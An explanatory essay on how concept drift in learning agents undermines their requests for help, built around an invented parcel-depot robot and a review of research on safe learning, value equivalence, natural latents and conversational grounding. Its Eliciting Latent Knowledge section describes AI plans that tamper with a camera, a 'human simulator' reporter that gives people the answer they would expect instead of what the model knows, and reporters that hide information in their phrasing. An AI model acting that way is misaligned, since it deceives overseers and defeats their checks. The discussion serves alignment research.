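# Help requests from learning agents whose concepts drift away from human ones

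## What a help request has to convey, and where changing concepts break it

A help request is a message in which an agent, such as a robot or a program that carries out tasks on a computer, reports that it is unsure or stuck and asks a person for information, a decision or an action. Engineers build such requests into learning systems because a system facing something new often does better by asking than by guessing. How well the person can help depends on how well they understand what the agent is unsure about. That understanding can weaken over time, because an agent that keeps learning may come to group things differently from the way its helpers do.

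In an invented example, a robot in a parcel depot learns the category "fragile" from several thousand parcels labeled by staff, who apply the label to glassware and electronics but not to clothes or books. Over the following months, the robot continues to learn from breakages, and its category shifts to cover whatever breaks when the gripper holds it at one point. The category now includes overfilled bags of clothing, which split at the seam, but excludes laptops in stiff boxes, which survive the gripper. The wording of the robot's help request has not changed, so when it is in doubt, it still shows a picture on a screen and asks, "Is this fragile?"

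### What has changed in the robot

The category belongs to the robot's world model, which is what the robot has learned about how its surroundings divide up and behave, and which it uses to predict and plan. Researchers apply the term to many different systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators, while *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The latter defines it as a compression, under finite computing resources, of how the physical world changes from one state to the next. Because such a model can't keep everything, it keeps what it needs for prediction. For a gripper over a conveyor belt, that means information about seams and stiffness, but little about what an object costs to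 replace.

World-model drift occurs when further learning moves a model's categories and predictions away from those its human helpers use. Drift can come from successful learning, as when the robot's new category predicts breakages better than the old one did. It tends to occur in the parts of the model that matter for the agent's job because, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out, an agent's own experience improves its model in the regions where its decisions depend on it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar pressure in human inquiry, where concepts split, merge and shift their boundaries as people try to predict more. It also gives a reason to expect drift to have limits, since human groups on different continents form similar concepts around the same stable regularities without coordinating, and perhaps learning machines will too. But the regularities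 this robot meets come from lifting parcels with a suction cup, which none of the staff has ever done.

Drift can end in an ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a model recognises, and two parties' ontologies are mismatched when a concept in one has no exact counterpart in the other. De Blanc (2011) measured the resulting loss in a toy example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent models a corridor as four positions in a row and then learns that there are five. De Blanc's program searched for a pair of translations, old model to new and new to old, under which each model best predicted the other's movements and sensor readings. The two ends of the corridor matched exactly. The middle one of the five positions had no match, and the translation split it almost evenly between the two inner positions of the old model, 0.503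 to 0.496. An end position translated into the old model and back returns as itself, but the middle position does so with a probability of only 0.276. A speaker limited to the four-position vocabulary could therefore report the ends exactly but could not reliably report the middle. De Blanc was concerned with goals, which may lose their meaning when an agent replaces the ontology that defined them, but the same calculation applies to questions.

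In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), the Alignment Research Center considers far larger mismatches than the parcel robot's. People might think in rigid bodies where an AI system thinks in atoms, or the system might forecast how a society will change using principles that don't involve what individuals believe. The Center worries most about a messier kind of mismatch, in which a person would not recognise the system's internal structure as an abstraction at all. These are worst cases reached by argument, and the Center thinks the deep physical mismatch is unlikely. The parcel robot's category can be paraphrased in English as "things that break when you lift them by one point", but its request still goes wrong.

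### The five steps of a request

Liang, Ricci and colleagues, in *I Can't Help Myself!*, combine an account of how children learn to ask questions with a checklist for mobile robots to get four stages: initiation, formulation (whom to ask, when and where), expression, and evaluation of the response. When the problem lies in the agent's concepts, the choice of whom to ask matters less, and identifying the content of the doubt and getting the helper's answer should be separate steps. In the resulting sequence, the agent notices that it is uncertain, identifies what it is uncertain about, and words a question. The person then answers, and the agent uses the answer.

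Suppose the robot asks for help whenever it puts the chance that a parcel is fragile between 30 and 70 per cent. It now puts the chance for a boxed laptop at 2 per cent, so it doesn't ask, although the staff would have wanted it to, and the box travels at the bottom of a cage under forty kilos of cat litter. Meanwhile, the robot asks them about bags of T-shirts, which none of them would hesitate over. Drift has changed which parcels the robot is unsure about, and it has no estimate of which ones the staff would be unsure about.

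When a full bag comes down the belt, the robot is unsure whether the seam will hold if the suction cup lifts the bag by its corner. This uncertainty is about the parcel and the grip together, but the picture on the screen shows only the parcel, so the grip is left out before the question is even worded. How much it helps to ask about the right thing probably varies with the work, but there is some evidence from programming. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in software tasks, information about errors had the strongest association with an agent's success, ahead of implementation details and well ahead of abstract statements of the goal. A request seems to help most when it identifies the specific point where the work is stuck.

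The robot must then put its request into words. Its only word for its category is the one it learned from the labels, and breakages give it no feedback on whether that word still fits. Even without drift, an agent that notices a doubt may not be able to phrase it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier tests in which language models struggled to ask good clarifying questions even when they had detected an ambiguity.

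The person looks at a bag of T-shirts and presses "No", which is correct by the usual standards for parcels. But that answer is about the contents, and the robot needed one about the seam.

The robot applies the "No" to its own category, lowers its estimate, lifts the bag by the corner and splits it. If the robot also tracks how well each answer predicts the outcome, it will rate the staff as poor judges of fragility. If it weighs its sources sensibly, it will then learn to discount their answers, even though those answers were honest and competent. Answers can also fail because they come in a form the agent can't represent. When Liang and colleagues sent a remotely steered robot through university buildings to ask for directions, 47 of the 68 sets of directions were ambiguous without the accompanying gesture.

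A request can still work after the agent's concepts have drifted. In *Alignment Games*, a theoretical framework for repairing differences of concept between people and AI systems, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) argue that collaborators need only enough agreement that their remaining differences do not matter for the task. If the depot handled only wine glasses, and the robot's category and the staff's agreed on those, every question would still work however much the categories differed on other items. Problems arise with parcels on which the two categories disagree, and these may be rare for a long time before a change in the mix of parcels makes them common.

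### Three changes that are easy to confuse

A changed world model, a changed use of words and poorly calibrated uncertainty can each occur without the other two, so the robot's trouble may be neither a language problem nor a poor sense of its own uncertainty.

With world-model drift alone, the robot could grip according to its breakage category and still use "fragile" exactly as the staff do, if the part of it that chooses words kept practising on the staff's labels. It would ask a different question about the overfilled bag, perhaps "Will this split if I lift it by the corner?"

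Language drift occurs when a trained agent's use of words moves away from ordinary human use, in form or in meaning. It can happen without any change in the agent's underlying categories. For example, a robot that still sorts parcels the same way the staff do might start asking "Glass?" about every doubtful item, because the shorter question got quicker replies in training.

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results. Of the parcels to which a well-calibrated robot gives a 70 per cent chance of breaking, about 70 in every 100 break. A robot could share the staff's category and their word for it but still ask for help far too seldom, because it is 99 per cent confident in judgements that are right only 80 per cent of the time.

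In the depot, the first two changes have happened together, since the robot's category changed and the meaning of its word changed with it. The robot's calibration may still be excellent. An engineer who checks it will compare the robot's estimates with actual breakages, and so with the robot's own category. The robot could score perfectly on that check and still ask a question that means something different to everyone else in the building. Ordinary-sounding language is no better as a check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* raises the possibility that, as language models grow more capable, it will become unclear whether their words explain their own beliefs or only predict what a person would say. Correct use of "fragile" might then show only that a model has learned how people talk.

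### Visible failure and silent misreading

If the robot had made up a name for its new category and asked, "Is this class 7?", the person would not have known what it meant and, given any means of replying, would have said so. This is a visible failure, because the person can tell that they do not understand the request. "Is this fragile?" produces a silent misreading, in which the person thinks they understand the request but takes it to be about something else. A listener will ask what a speaker means only if they notice that something is missing. In a silent misreading nothing seems to be missing, because the word is familiar, the picture is clear, and an answer comes to mind at once.

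Medicine is a close human parallel because doctors also give everyday words specialised meanings. *The TouCAN Codebook* (Consolandi, Floris and colleagues, 2025) analyses 32 conversations between doctors and patients with newly diagnosed pancreatic cancer. It separates explicit misunderstandings, which somebody declares, from implicit ones, in which each speaker works within a different frame of meaning. One patient thought a "lesion" was something that opens, like a wound, and asked about the word. In another conversation, a doctor asked about allergies, meaning allergies to drugs, and the patient's partner mentioned seasonal ones. The doctor could catch this mistake because the reply named the kind of allergy. A bare "yes" would not have revealed it, and the depot's screen accepts only "yes" or "no".

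Nearly all the misunderstandings in those conversations were eventually corrected. The exceptions were cases where the doctor gave an evasive answer. This is somewhat encouraging, but the researchers worked from transcripts, so they could find a misunderstanding only if it left some trace in the words. A misunderstanding that nobody noticed would often leave no trace.

A survey can avoid this problem by asking people directly what they think a phrase means. Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, asked 215 adults without medical training 13 questions at the Minnesota State Fair. Only 21 per cent knew that "impressive" findings on an X-ray are generally bad news. Two per cent understood "occult infection" as a hidden infection, and more thought it had to do with a curse. Few people understood unfamiliar words either (9 per cent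 knew "febrile"), but someone who doesn't recognise a word has a reason to ask about it. More confident respondents were generally right more often, so any hesitation by a helper is worth recording.

People may rarely suspect that a familiar word means something different to someone else, partly because they overestimate how widely others share their concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and had each of them guess how many others would agree. Two people picked at random agreed about half the time, but across most of the range of actual agreement, people expected about two thirds of others to agree with them. Similarity judgements are sensitive to small differences, and two people who disagree about finches and penguins will mostly still point to the same bird.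 The overconfidence matters more for help requests, because it removes the motive to check that both sides mean the same thing by a word.

People can miss even obvious breakdowns in communication. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students chat by text about a cartoon. Four times in each chat, for 30 seconds each time, the software connected them to strangers who were discussing a different cartoon. Between 27 and 42 per cent of the students, depending on the analysis, did not notice. The samples were small, with 20 students in each of two studies. The true detection rate may also be lower than reported, because some students who said they noticed may only have been suspicious. In control chats with no switching, 6 of 20 students also said there had been some.

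Ordinary words whose meanings have drifted are therefore more dangerous than invented ones. The jargon that some current language models invent at least makes readers stop, but when a drifted agent uses plain English, they answer without realizing they may have misunderstood the request.

### Which evidence can test which step

Researchers can use formal theory to work out when a question is worth asking and how far an agent should trust the reply, so it applies to noticing a doubt and using the answer. Experiments on conversation test the wording and the answer by examining how people build common ground (what they know or assume together) and repair misunderstandings once they spot them. Robot studies with live helpers can cover the whole sequence and show whether the job got done. Training experiments show how different rewards affect an agent's wording. For the second step, picking out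 what the doubt concerns, researchers can look for changed categories by taking measurements inside networks, without relying on the agent's words. Tests of translation methods examine whether people can use the results of those measurements. Records of current agents show when they ask and how they phrase requests in real work, but seldom what category lay behind the phrase.

A test can also miss silent misreading because of how it models the helper. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a language-model agent has to choose the cheapest of four suppliers within a delivery limit it hasn't been told. A script plays the human and, when it answers, returns the true limit. This tests the timing of questions well, but the answer cannot be wrong. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a language model as the simulated user and tells it to push back on vague questions and object to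 irrelevant ones, so the exchange includes visible failures. Neither test includes a user who misreads a question and answers it anyway, such as one who reads "fragile", thinks of china and presses "No".

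## What formal theory says about asking for help and about learned concepts

### What an answer is worth

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate the loss from a misread question. Suppose the parcel robot can lift a parcel with either a suction cup at one corner or a padded clamp round the middle. Parcels with weak seams split under the cup, while stiff parcels slip out of the clamp and fall. When the robot is unsure about a parcel, it considers either grip equally likely to be the wrong one. The wrong grip causes a breakage, which counts as a loss of 100, and the right grip causes no loss. The robot can also set the parcel aside for the staff to load by hand, which counts as a loss of 10.

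Guessing a grip gives an expected loss of 50, so a robot that can't ask should set the parcel aside and lose 10. A robot that can ask "Is this fragile?" can use the clamp after a "Yes" and the cup after a "No". From past experience, it expects the right answer 95 per cent of the time, so it expects to break one parcel in twenty, an average loss of 5. Asking therefore looks better than setting the parcel aside, with half the expected loss.

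Now suppose drift has cut the real accuracy to 60 per cent, although the staff answer as carefully as before. The robot breaks 40 of every 100 parcels it asks about, for an average loss of 40. If it had never asked, its average loss would have been 10.

Let *a* be the share of answers that lead to the right grip. The loss from asking is 100 × (1 − *a*), which is less than 10 only if *a* is above 90 per cent. This break-even accuracy rises to 92 per cent if each interruption adds a loss of 2 for the staff. If instead the loss from a breakage is 1,000 rather than 100, it rises to 99 per cent, so a rate of misunderstanding that hardly matters for T-shirts can make it a mistake to ask about vaccines. The break-even accuracy is also 90 per cent for a robot with only the cup, which would set parcels aside after a "Yes" and lift them after a "No". Half its questions would lead to a loss of 10 and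 the other half to a loss of 100 × (1 − *a*). The average is 5 + 50 × (1 − *a*), which equals 10 when *a* is 0.9.

Even a little disagreement can push accuracy below that bar. Assume that the staff answer the question they have in mind correctly 95 per cent of the time. Where their category and the robot's agree, the robot then picks the right grip 95 per cent of the time. Where the categories disagree, a correct answer leads to the wrong grip, so the robot is right only 5 per cent of the time. If the categories disagree on a share *d* of the parcels the robot asks about, its accuracy is 0.95 − 0.9*d*, which is 90 per cent when *d* is one eighteenth and 60 per cent when *d* is seven eighteenths. After drift, the parcels the robot asks about are often the ones on which the categories disagree.

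A robot that knew the answers it received were only 60 per cent accurate would ignore them, set the parcels aside and lose 10. Apart from any loss from asking itself, an answer of known reliability can't make a rational agent worse off on average, because the agent can ignore it. The harm comes from the difference between the accuracy the robot assumes and the answers' actual accuracy.

If the robot can see its breakages, it will soon close that gap. In twenty questions it expects one breakage and sees about eight, so it lowers its estimate and goes back to setting parcels aside instead of asking. Its loss falls from 40 to 10, but a question that the staff understood would have reduced it to 5, so the robot now goes without help it could have had. It also had to break parcels to learn this, and learning through such mistakes would be unacceptable in surgery or driving.

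### A guarantee for agents that ask before they act

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must avoid disasters rather than learn from them. At each of *T* steps, the agent receives an input, such as a description of a parcel, and either acts or queries a mentor. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every input, and a query reveals the mentor's action for the current input. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all *T* steps.

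The agent never sees these payoffs, because people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. All its feedback comes from the mentor. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through every step without a disaster, minus the agent's own chance. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as *T* grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

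In general no agent can do both. The proof divides the range of inputs into many narrow sections and makes one of two actions safe in each, with no pattern across sections, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent with the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but together they make catastrophe nearly certain, even though the mentor would have acted with perfect safety.

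The two aims become compatible under two conditions. First, the mentor's policy must come from a class of rules simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. The theorem states this condition in terms of the Littlestone or VC dimension, standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns a class of rules can reproduce. With the VC dimension, it also requires that the inputs are not too concentrated. The second condition is local generalization, which means that if the agent at input *x* takes the action the mentor would take at a different input *x′*, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own action at *x* by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x′*, for some constant *L*. An answer about one parcel is therefore a good guide to nearby parcels.

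The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. On randomly chosen steps, it queries the mentor and shifts weight away from the policies that got the answer wrong. On the other steps, it samples a policy according to the weights and considers the action that policy recommends. It then finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor prescribed the same action, and if that input is too far from the current one, it queries the mentor before acting. The random queries keep mistakes rare, while querying on unfamiliar inputs limits the harm each mistake can do.

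With *n* numbers describing each input, the bound on regret shrinks as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the bound on queries grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the bound for a million steps is roughly 100,000 queries, or a tenth of all steps, with one number per input, and about 720,000 with ten. A real agent might need far fewer queries, since these are upper limits, but for inputs as rich as camera images the theorem guarantees self-sufficiency only in the very long run.

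A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee to environments where the agent's actions affect what it encounters next and may permanently close off some options. The agent must also earn reward. Its average shortfall against the mentor still approaches zero, and so does its rate of asking. The number of queries now grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), which is about 32,000 for a million steps and one number per input, although the guarantee against catastrophe tightens more slowly than before.

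### Where the guarantee needs a shared state

In this theory, the mentor sees the same input as the agent and replies with an action, so there is no worded question to misread. In the depot, the mentor would be a colleague who stands at the belt, takes in everything the robot's sensors register, and chooses the cup or the clamp. The colleague can choose badly, and the theorem allows for this by measuring the agent against the mentor.

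We can make the depot fit the theory by treating the whole chain as the mentor, from the picture on the screen and the word "fragile" to the button and the grip that follows. The chain assigns a grip to every parcel, so the theorem applies if the chain's rule is simple enough and meets the other conditions. But the theorem then guarantees only that the robot will do nearly as well as a chain that picks the wrong grip 40 times in 100. The robot would learn the misreadings too, and then gradually stop asking. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. Even a careful employee doesn't meet that standard if they answer a different question from the one the robot needs answered.

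Drift also threatens local generalization, because "distance" means distance in some numerical description of the inputs. The agent doesn't need to know the description, but it must be able to tell how far a new input is from the ones it has stored. The 2025 paper uses spots on an X-ray to illustrate a bad description. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would still place the two spots close together, while a better one would place them far apart. Plaut and colleagues concede that recognising unfamiliar inputs is not trivial, though they expect it to be easier than constructing a good description in full.

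Suppose the robot measures distance in its own learned representation, which after months of breakages records seams and stiffness and little else. A boxed laptop and a box of books are now only 0.01 apart. The staff have told the robot that the books can go at the bottom of a cage. When the laptop arrives, the robot treats it as familiar because it is so close to the books, and puts it at the bottom without asking. If the laptop would certainly survive at the top but has only a 0.4 chance at the bottom, the payoff changes by 0.6 over a distance of 0.01, so *L* must be at least 60. If the representation has merged the two parcels completely, their distance is zero and no *L* is large enough. A stricter threshold for familiarity won't help, because a distance of zero passes every threshold.

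The follow-up paper reports that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalization, even when the mentor's policy is simple and the inputs are well spread out. But the algorithm's random questions don't depend on whether an input looks familiar to the robot. Over a million steps, with one number per input, the algorithm asks for help at random on about one step in ten. Some of those questions would show the staff a boxed laptop, and the robot would receive conflicting answers about parcels it can't tell apart. One conflict might be a mistake, but repeated conflicts would suggest that the staff are drawing a distinction the robot no longer makes. It therefore seems worth keeping some random questions even in a system that appears to detect its own uncertainty.

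### Why a learner may merge what people keep apart

A robot could stop distinguishing a laptop from a box of books even if nothing went wrong in its training. Some reinforcement learning agents, which are trained by reward, plan with a learned model of the world. Engineers commonly train this model to predict the next state of the agent's surroundings as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should use that capacity for whatever planning needs.

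Planning of this kind relies on a value function, which gives each state the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted. The agent improves its estimates with the Bellman update, which adds the expected immediate reward in each state to γ times the estimated value of the next state, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions will plan identically with either model.

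Four parcels are enough to show what a value-equivalent model can leave out. The losses in this invented example are averages over many lifts.

| Parcel | The staff's word | Loss with the cup | Loss with the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glasses in a thin carton | fragile | 80 | 5 |
| Overfilled bag of T-shirts | not fragile | 80 | 5 |
| Laptop in a stiff box | fragile | 2 | 60 |
| Books in a stiff box | not fragile | 2 | 60 |

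After the lift, each parcel goes into a cage, and the robot's value function assigns 10 to every caged parcel. With γ at 0.9, the update for lifting the laptop with the cup is −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, and the update for the books is the same. A model that mistook the laptop for books, and so predicted a caged box of books, would still produce 7. The glasses and the T-shirts are interchangeable in the same way. A model with only two kinds of parcel, weak and stiff, therefore plans the lifts exactly as well as a model with four.

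Each of those two kinds contains one parcel the staff call "fragile" and one they don't, so no rule that uses only "weak" and "stiff" can recover what the staff mean by "fragile". This is an ontology mismatch, and it doesn't make the robot perform any worse by its own measure.

The mismatch disappears if the robot has to plan for more. Suppose we add a value function in which a caged laptop has a value of −40, because heavier parcels will land on top of it. The correct update for the laptop is now −2 + 0.9 × (−40), or −38, while the merged model, which predicts books, still gives 7. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until only the model that describes the surroundings perfectly remains. They also bound how fast the set shrinks. In a world with four states and two actions, 24 free numbers describe the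 transitions between states. Given policies that between them cover both actions, two independent value functions leave at most 16 of those numbers undetermined, three leave at most 8, and four leave none.

So reward permits merging but doesn't force it. The perfect model always belongs to the equivalent set too, so a learner with capacity to spare might keep all four parcels apart. Which model it ends up with depends on its size and on how training selects among equivalent models. There is some pressure towards the merged model because, as Grimm and colleagues point out, an agent can pick the simplest equivalent model without giving anything up. They also prove that fitting a model to predict the next state can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, which gives engineers a reason to train for value directly. They see the principle at work in several successful systems,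 including the game-playing program MuZero. A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes ignoring details unrelated to the task as a strength.

By this reasoning, the concepts of a robot that only lifts parcels should drift further from the staff's than those of a robot that also stacks them, prices their insurance and handles complaints. The second robot might still group parcels in its own way, but it would at least have to distinguish a laptop from books.

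### Translating what the agent represents, or predicting what a person would think

Teaching the robot to describe parcels in the staff's words, with the staff's own judgements as training data, might not repair the mismatch, because such data can't determine what the robot learns to say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* explains why. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the trick internally, even though the footage doesn't show it.

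The proposed remedy is a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person who saw the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Wherever the person's belief is correct, the two give the same answer, so they have the same training loss. If the people sometimes make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it copies those mistakes.

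Suppose the gripper's force sensor in the depot detects a tear in the lining of a bag that looks ordinary on the screen. The staff have trained a reporter to label parcels "damaged" or "sound", using thousands of parcels whose damage was easy to see. A translator would label this bag "damaged", but a simulator would label it "sound", as would anyone looking at the picture. If a simulator worded the robot's help requests, the requests would cover what a person might wonder about on seeing the picture. They would seem sensible, but they would omit anything the robot had registered that the person could not see.

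*Eliciting latent knowledge* tries several ways of improving the data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the result, since the operator knows what really happened. A reporter that imitates an observer will fail on those cases. A reporter that reasons as well as it can within the human picture of the world will succeed on them, but it will still miss any trick that relies on physics unknown to people. A more ambitious plan is to search for changes to people's model of the world that would let them predict the footage as well as the predictor does. The best model may then contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". It may also keep the familiar concept but change its meaning, which is how the parcel robot came to ask about "fragile". A footnote describes this second outcome as "worse if the human doesn't notice the changed meaning".

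The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that 32 of 197 proposals won prizes for getting past every counterexample listed until then. The Center answered the main families of proposals with further counterexamples. One prize-winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly between similar situations. Suppose a thief puts up a false picture in front of the camera, a little faster at each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. A translator's answers would hardly change from one attempt to the next, whereas a simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". But it is hard to decide which situations count as close together. The natural measure is closeness in the predictor's internal state, but a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change to the state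 and a large change to the facts. Local generalization has the same weakness, because it also relies on closeness in a representation that nobody designed to match human ideas of closeness.

Another group of proposals would reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task. The reporter could then encode information in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Its words would drift from their ordinary meaning, while the second system could still interpret them correctly.

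The Center rejects a strategy once it can describe one consistent case, however unlikely, in which the strategy fails. Its arguments show that human judgements don't determine whether training produces a translator or a simulator, but they don't show that ordinary training usually produces a simulator. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* provides some contrary evidence. Simple readouts of a network's activity usually recovered the right answer even when the network's output was wrong.

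The depot also allows a later check, which the diamond example does not. If the robot forecasts that a seam will split when the cup lifts the bag by its corner, the lift will show whether the forecast was right. A simulator of the staff will score worse than a translator wherever the staff would have guessed wrong, so training on outcomes can distinguish the two for events that people eventually see. It can't do so for a word like "fragile", whose correct use depends on what people mean by it.

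### When two learners' concepts must translate

de Blanc stated the problem early on for goals, with the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent's programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc's proposal was to score each state of the new model by applying the old goal to its translation. In the corridor example, the goal of standing at the right-hand end came through intact.

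Temperature is also an example in *Natural Latents* (2025), where Wentworth and Lorell prove that some concepts must carry over from one model to another. A latent variable is something a model infers rather than observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who may use entirely different latent variables, and ask when Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew Bob's variable could work out hers.

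They assume that both agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, and that once either agent's latent variable is known, one part gives no further information about the other. They call this second condition mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to determine it. A variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

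If each part alone determines Alice's variable, then the variable consists of information that the two parts share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either observable part as his latent variable, since each part accounts for whatever it shares with the other. For Alice's variable to be a function of every variable Bob might choose, it must therefore be a function of each part alone.

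In a gas at equilibrium, any one region gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and two distant regions share no other information. Temperature is therefore nearly a natural latent. If an agent replaced atoms with quantum fields in its model of the world, the new model would still contain something that determined the temperature, as long as it made the same predictions about those regions as the old one. De Blanc's agent could then recover its goal.

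The theorem allows for small failures of mediation and redundancy. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether each batch had more heads or tails. The bias accounts for everything the batches share. The batches nearly always have the same majority, and the uncertainty that remains about one majority, given the other batch, averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. By the theorem, the bias then determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

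This is the best argument against expecting concepts to drift until they can't be translated into human ones, and ordinary experience supports it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings. They also note that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and that measurements have found similarities between networks. They suggest this happens because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what two parts of the world share, so a system that has to predict one part from the other with limited capacity will tend to represent it. A model trained only for value is pushed to do so only where the prediction affects its reward.

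Some of the parcel robot's concepts meet the conditions. If one sender ships 200 identical cartons of glasses, the first hundred journeys and the second hundred give similar estimates of how often such cartons break, and the two batches have little else in common. The breakage rate is therefore roughly a natural latent. If staff predict the breakages as well as the robot does, and their own ideas explain why the two batches turn out alike, they must have some concept that roughly determines the breakage rate, whatever they call it.

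The theorem is less help with the single overfilled bag. It starts from agreement about the observables, so its guarantee covers only the parts of the world on which the predictions match, and world-model drift changes predictions, among other things. The robot expects the seam to split under the suction cup, while the staff, who have never lifted anything with one, expect nothing in particular. Mediation also fails on the staff's side, because "fragile" in their sense doesn't explain why two full bags from the same sender both tend to split.

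Redundancy also fails, for a reason that applies to many help requests. If the picture of the bag determined the strength of the seam, the robot, which has the picture, would not be unsure about it. Whenever an agent has examined one of two observables and is still unsure about a variable, that variable is not redundant over the pair. It may be redundant over another pair, and in some situations no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if both observables determine some common quantity and that quantity accounts for the whole relation between them. A parcel's weight and its price are related, but neither determines anything that would explain the relation. A drifting agent can therefore keep the guarantee for many concepts and lack it for a disproportionate share of those it asks about.

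Where the guarantee holds, a translation exists, but the guarantee does not provide a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. A human simulator is still a risk at that stage, because it fits people's judgements as well as the true translation does.

They advise agents that want to communicate to use words for natural latents. The robot could follow this advice by asking, "Do this sender's bags usually split?" The sender's past bags and its future ones are both evidence about the answer, and the staff can check it in their records. A new sender has no records, so the robot might do better to show the staff both grips and let them choose one, which is the kind of answer the mentor gives in Plaut and colleagues' model. Nobody would need to agree on the meaning of "fragile", but the staff would have to learn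 how the cup and the clamp behave, and their choices would still have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

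## Experiments on how people establish what they are talking about

Letting the staff choose between two grips avoids the word "fragile", but they still have to know what the robot is unsure about. People face the same difficulty in ordinary conversation, and psychologists have studied since the 1960s how they get over it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process grounding. It is the joint work by which speaker and listener make sure that the listener has understood something well enough to count it as common ground. (AI researchers also use "grounding" for tying words to images or objects, which is perceptual grounding and a separate matter.)

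### What it takes to ask a question

Clark and Brennan analyse a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "Have a car?", he says "Yeah", and she answers "No". On their account, when the man finished his sentence he had only presented his question and had not yet managed to ask it.

The experiments follow the model in Clark and Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), which divides every contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker produces words for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood them, and the speaker registers that evidence. The acceptance phase can include smaller exchanges, such as "Have a car?" and "Yeah", which clear up a problem before the listener answers the speaker's question.

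What the listener does next depends on which of four states she thinks she is in. Either she didn't notice that anyone spoke, she noticed but didn't catch the words, she caught the words but didn't understand them, or she understood. In a silent misreading, she thinks she understood when she only caught the words. The acceptance phase doesn't protect against this, because it relies on her own judgment of whether she understood.

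Listeners are less likely to ask for clarification when one reading stands out. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes a 1983 experiment in which a student handed people on the Stanford campus a photograph of four types of flower and asked how they would describe the colour of "this flower". When no flower was prominent, 85 per cent asked which one he meant. When one was slightly more prominent than the others, only 45 per cent asked, and the rest described that flower at once. One reason, proposed in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982), is that listeners assume a speaker has designed an utterance so that they in particular can work out what it means. A worker who assumes this of the robot will conclude that the obvious reading of "fragile" is the intended one.

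People can't understand each other perfectly, so they aim to meet the grounding criterion, which is that speaker and listener both believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. In the depot, "well enough" means answers above the break-even accuracy of 90 per cent. But the criterion concerns what the parties believe, so a robot that overrates the answers it gets will wrongly think it has met the criterion. The two sides can also hold different criteria. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who is teaching a five-year-old a game and keeps checking that the child understands long after the child feels sure. A worker with forty parcels waiting will probably settle for less certainty than the robot needs.

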